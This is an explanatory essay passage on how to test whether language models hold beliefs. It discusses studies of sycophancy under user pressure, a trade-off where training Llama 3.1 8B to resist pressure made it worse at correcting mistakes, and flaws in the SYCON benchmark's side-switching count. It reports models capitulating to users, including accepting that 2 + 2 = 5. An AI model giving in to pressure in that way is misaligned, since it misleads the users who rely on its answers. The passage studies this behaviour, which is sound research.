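Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep their right answers under pressure, which often made them worse at accepting evidence. On one set of factual claims, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. Training on both skills together reduced the problem but did not remove it. The parts of the network that drove the two kinds of revision overlapped considerably, which may explain why suppressing one without the other is hard. The models were small, and larger ones may separate the two better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's recalculations suggest. But a developer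 who advertises a model's steadiness under pressure should also report how the model responds when the user is right.

Some tests are designed in a way that rewards models for sticking to their positions. SYCON, a benchmark for sycophancy, counts how often a model changes sides in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) applied SYCON's method to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence, so a model that started with the wrong view should have revised it. The method recorded a change of sides in 25 of them. It also missed nine conversations in which another judge found that the model had accommodated the user without switching sides. Using this count to measure belief would penalise models for learning from evidence and overlook some cases of sycophancy.

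*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third requirement to staying firm and updating: irrelevant material shouldn't affect the belief. A model might keep its accusation against Dana when players protest and drop it when her card clears her, but also drop it after a long digression about the weather. Its revisions would then depend on how much text had gone by as well as on evidence.

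The demand for revision seems to conflict with core beliefs, which people often keep despite contrary evidence. They may explain the evidence away, and some philosophers think that a few of these beliefs help determine what counts as evidence at all. Someone who would never give up her belief that the Earth is round still believes it. But refusing to revise a claim isn't good evidence of belief on its own, since a filter that blocked the sentence "The Earth is flat" would also keep blocking it whatever the argument. The person's belief affects how she thinks about navigation, time zones and the route of a long flight, whereas nothing else in the filter's system would depend on the shape of the Earth.

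The test of revision may not be usable for the most secure claims. It is hard to say what would be good evidence against 2 + 2 = 4, so an observer has to rely more on what the model does with the claim. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as capitulating when it accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 or suspended judgement about the sum. If such a model then adds up a restaurant bill correctly, its concession is poor evidence that its arithmetic has changed.
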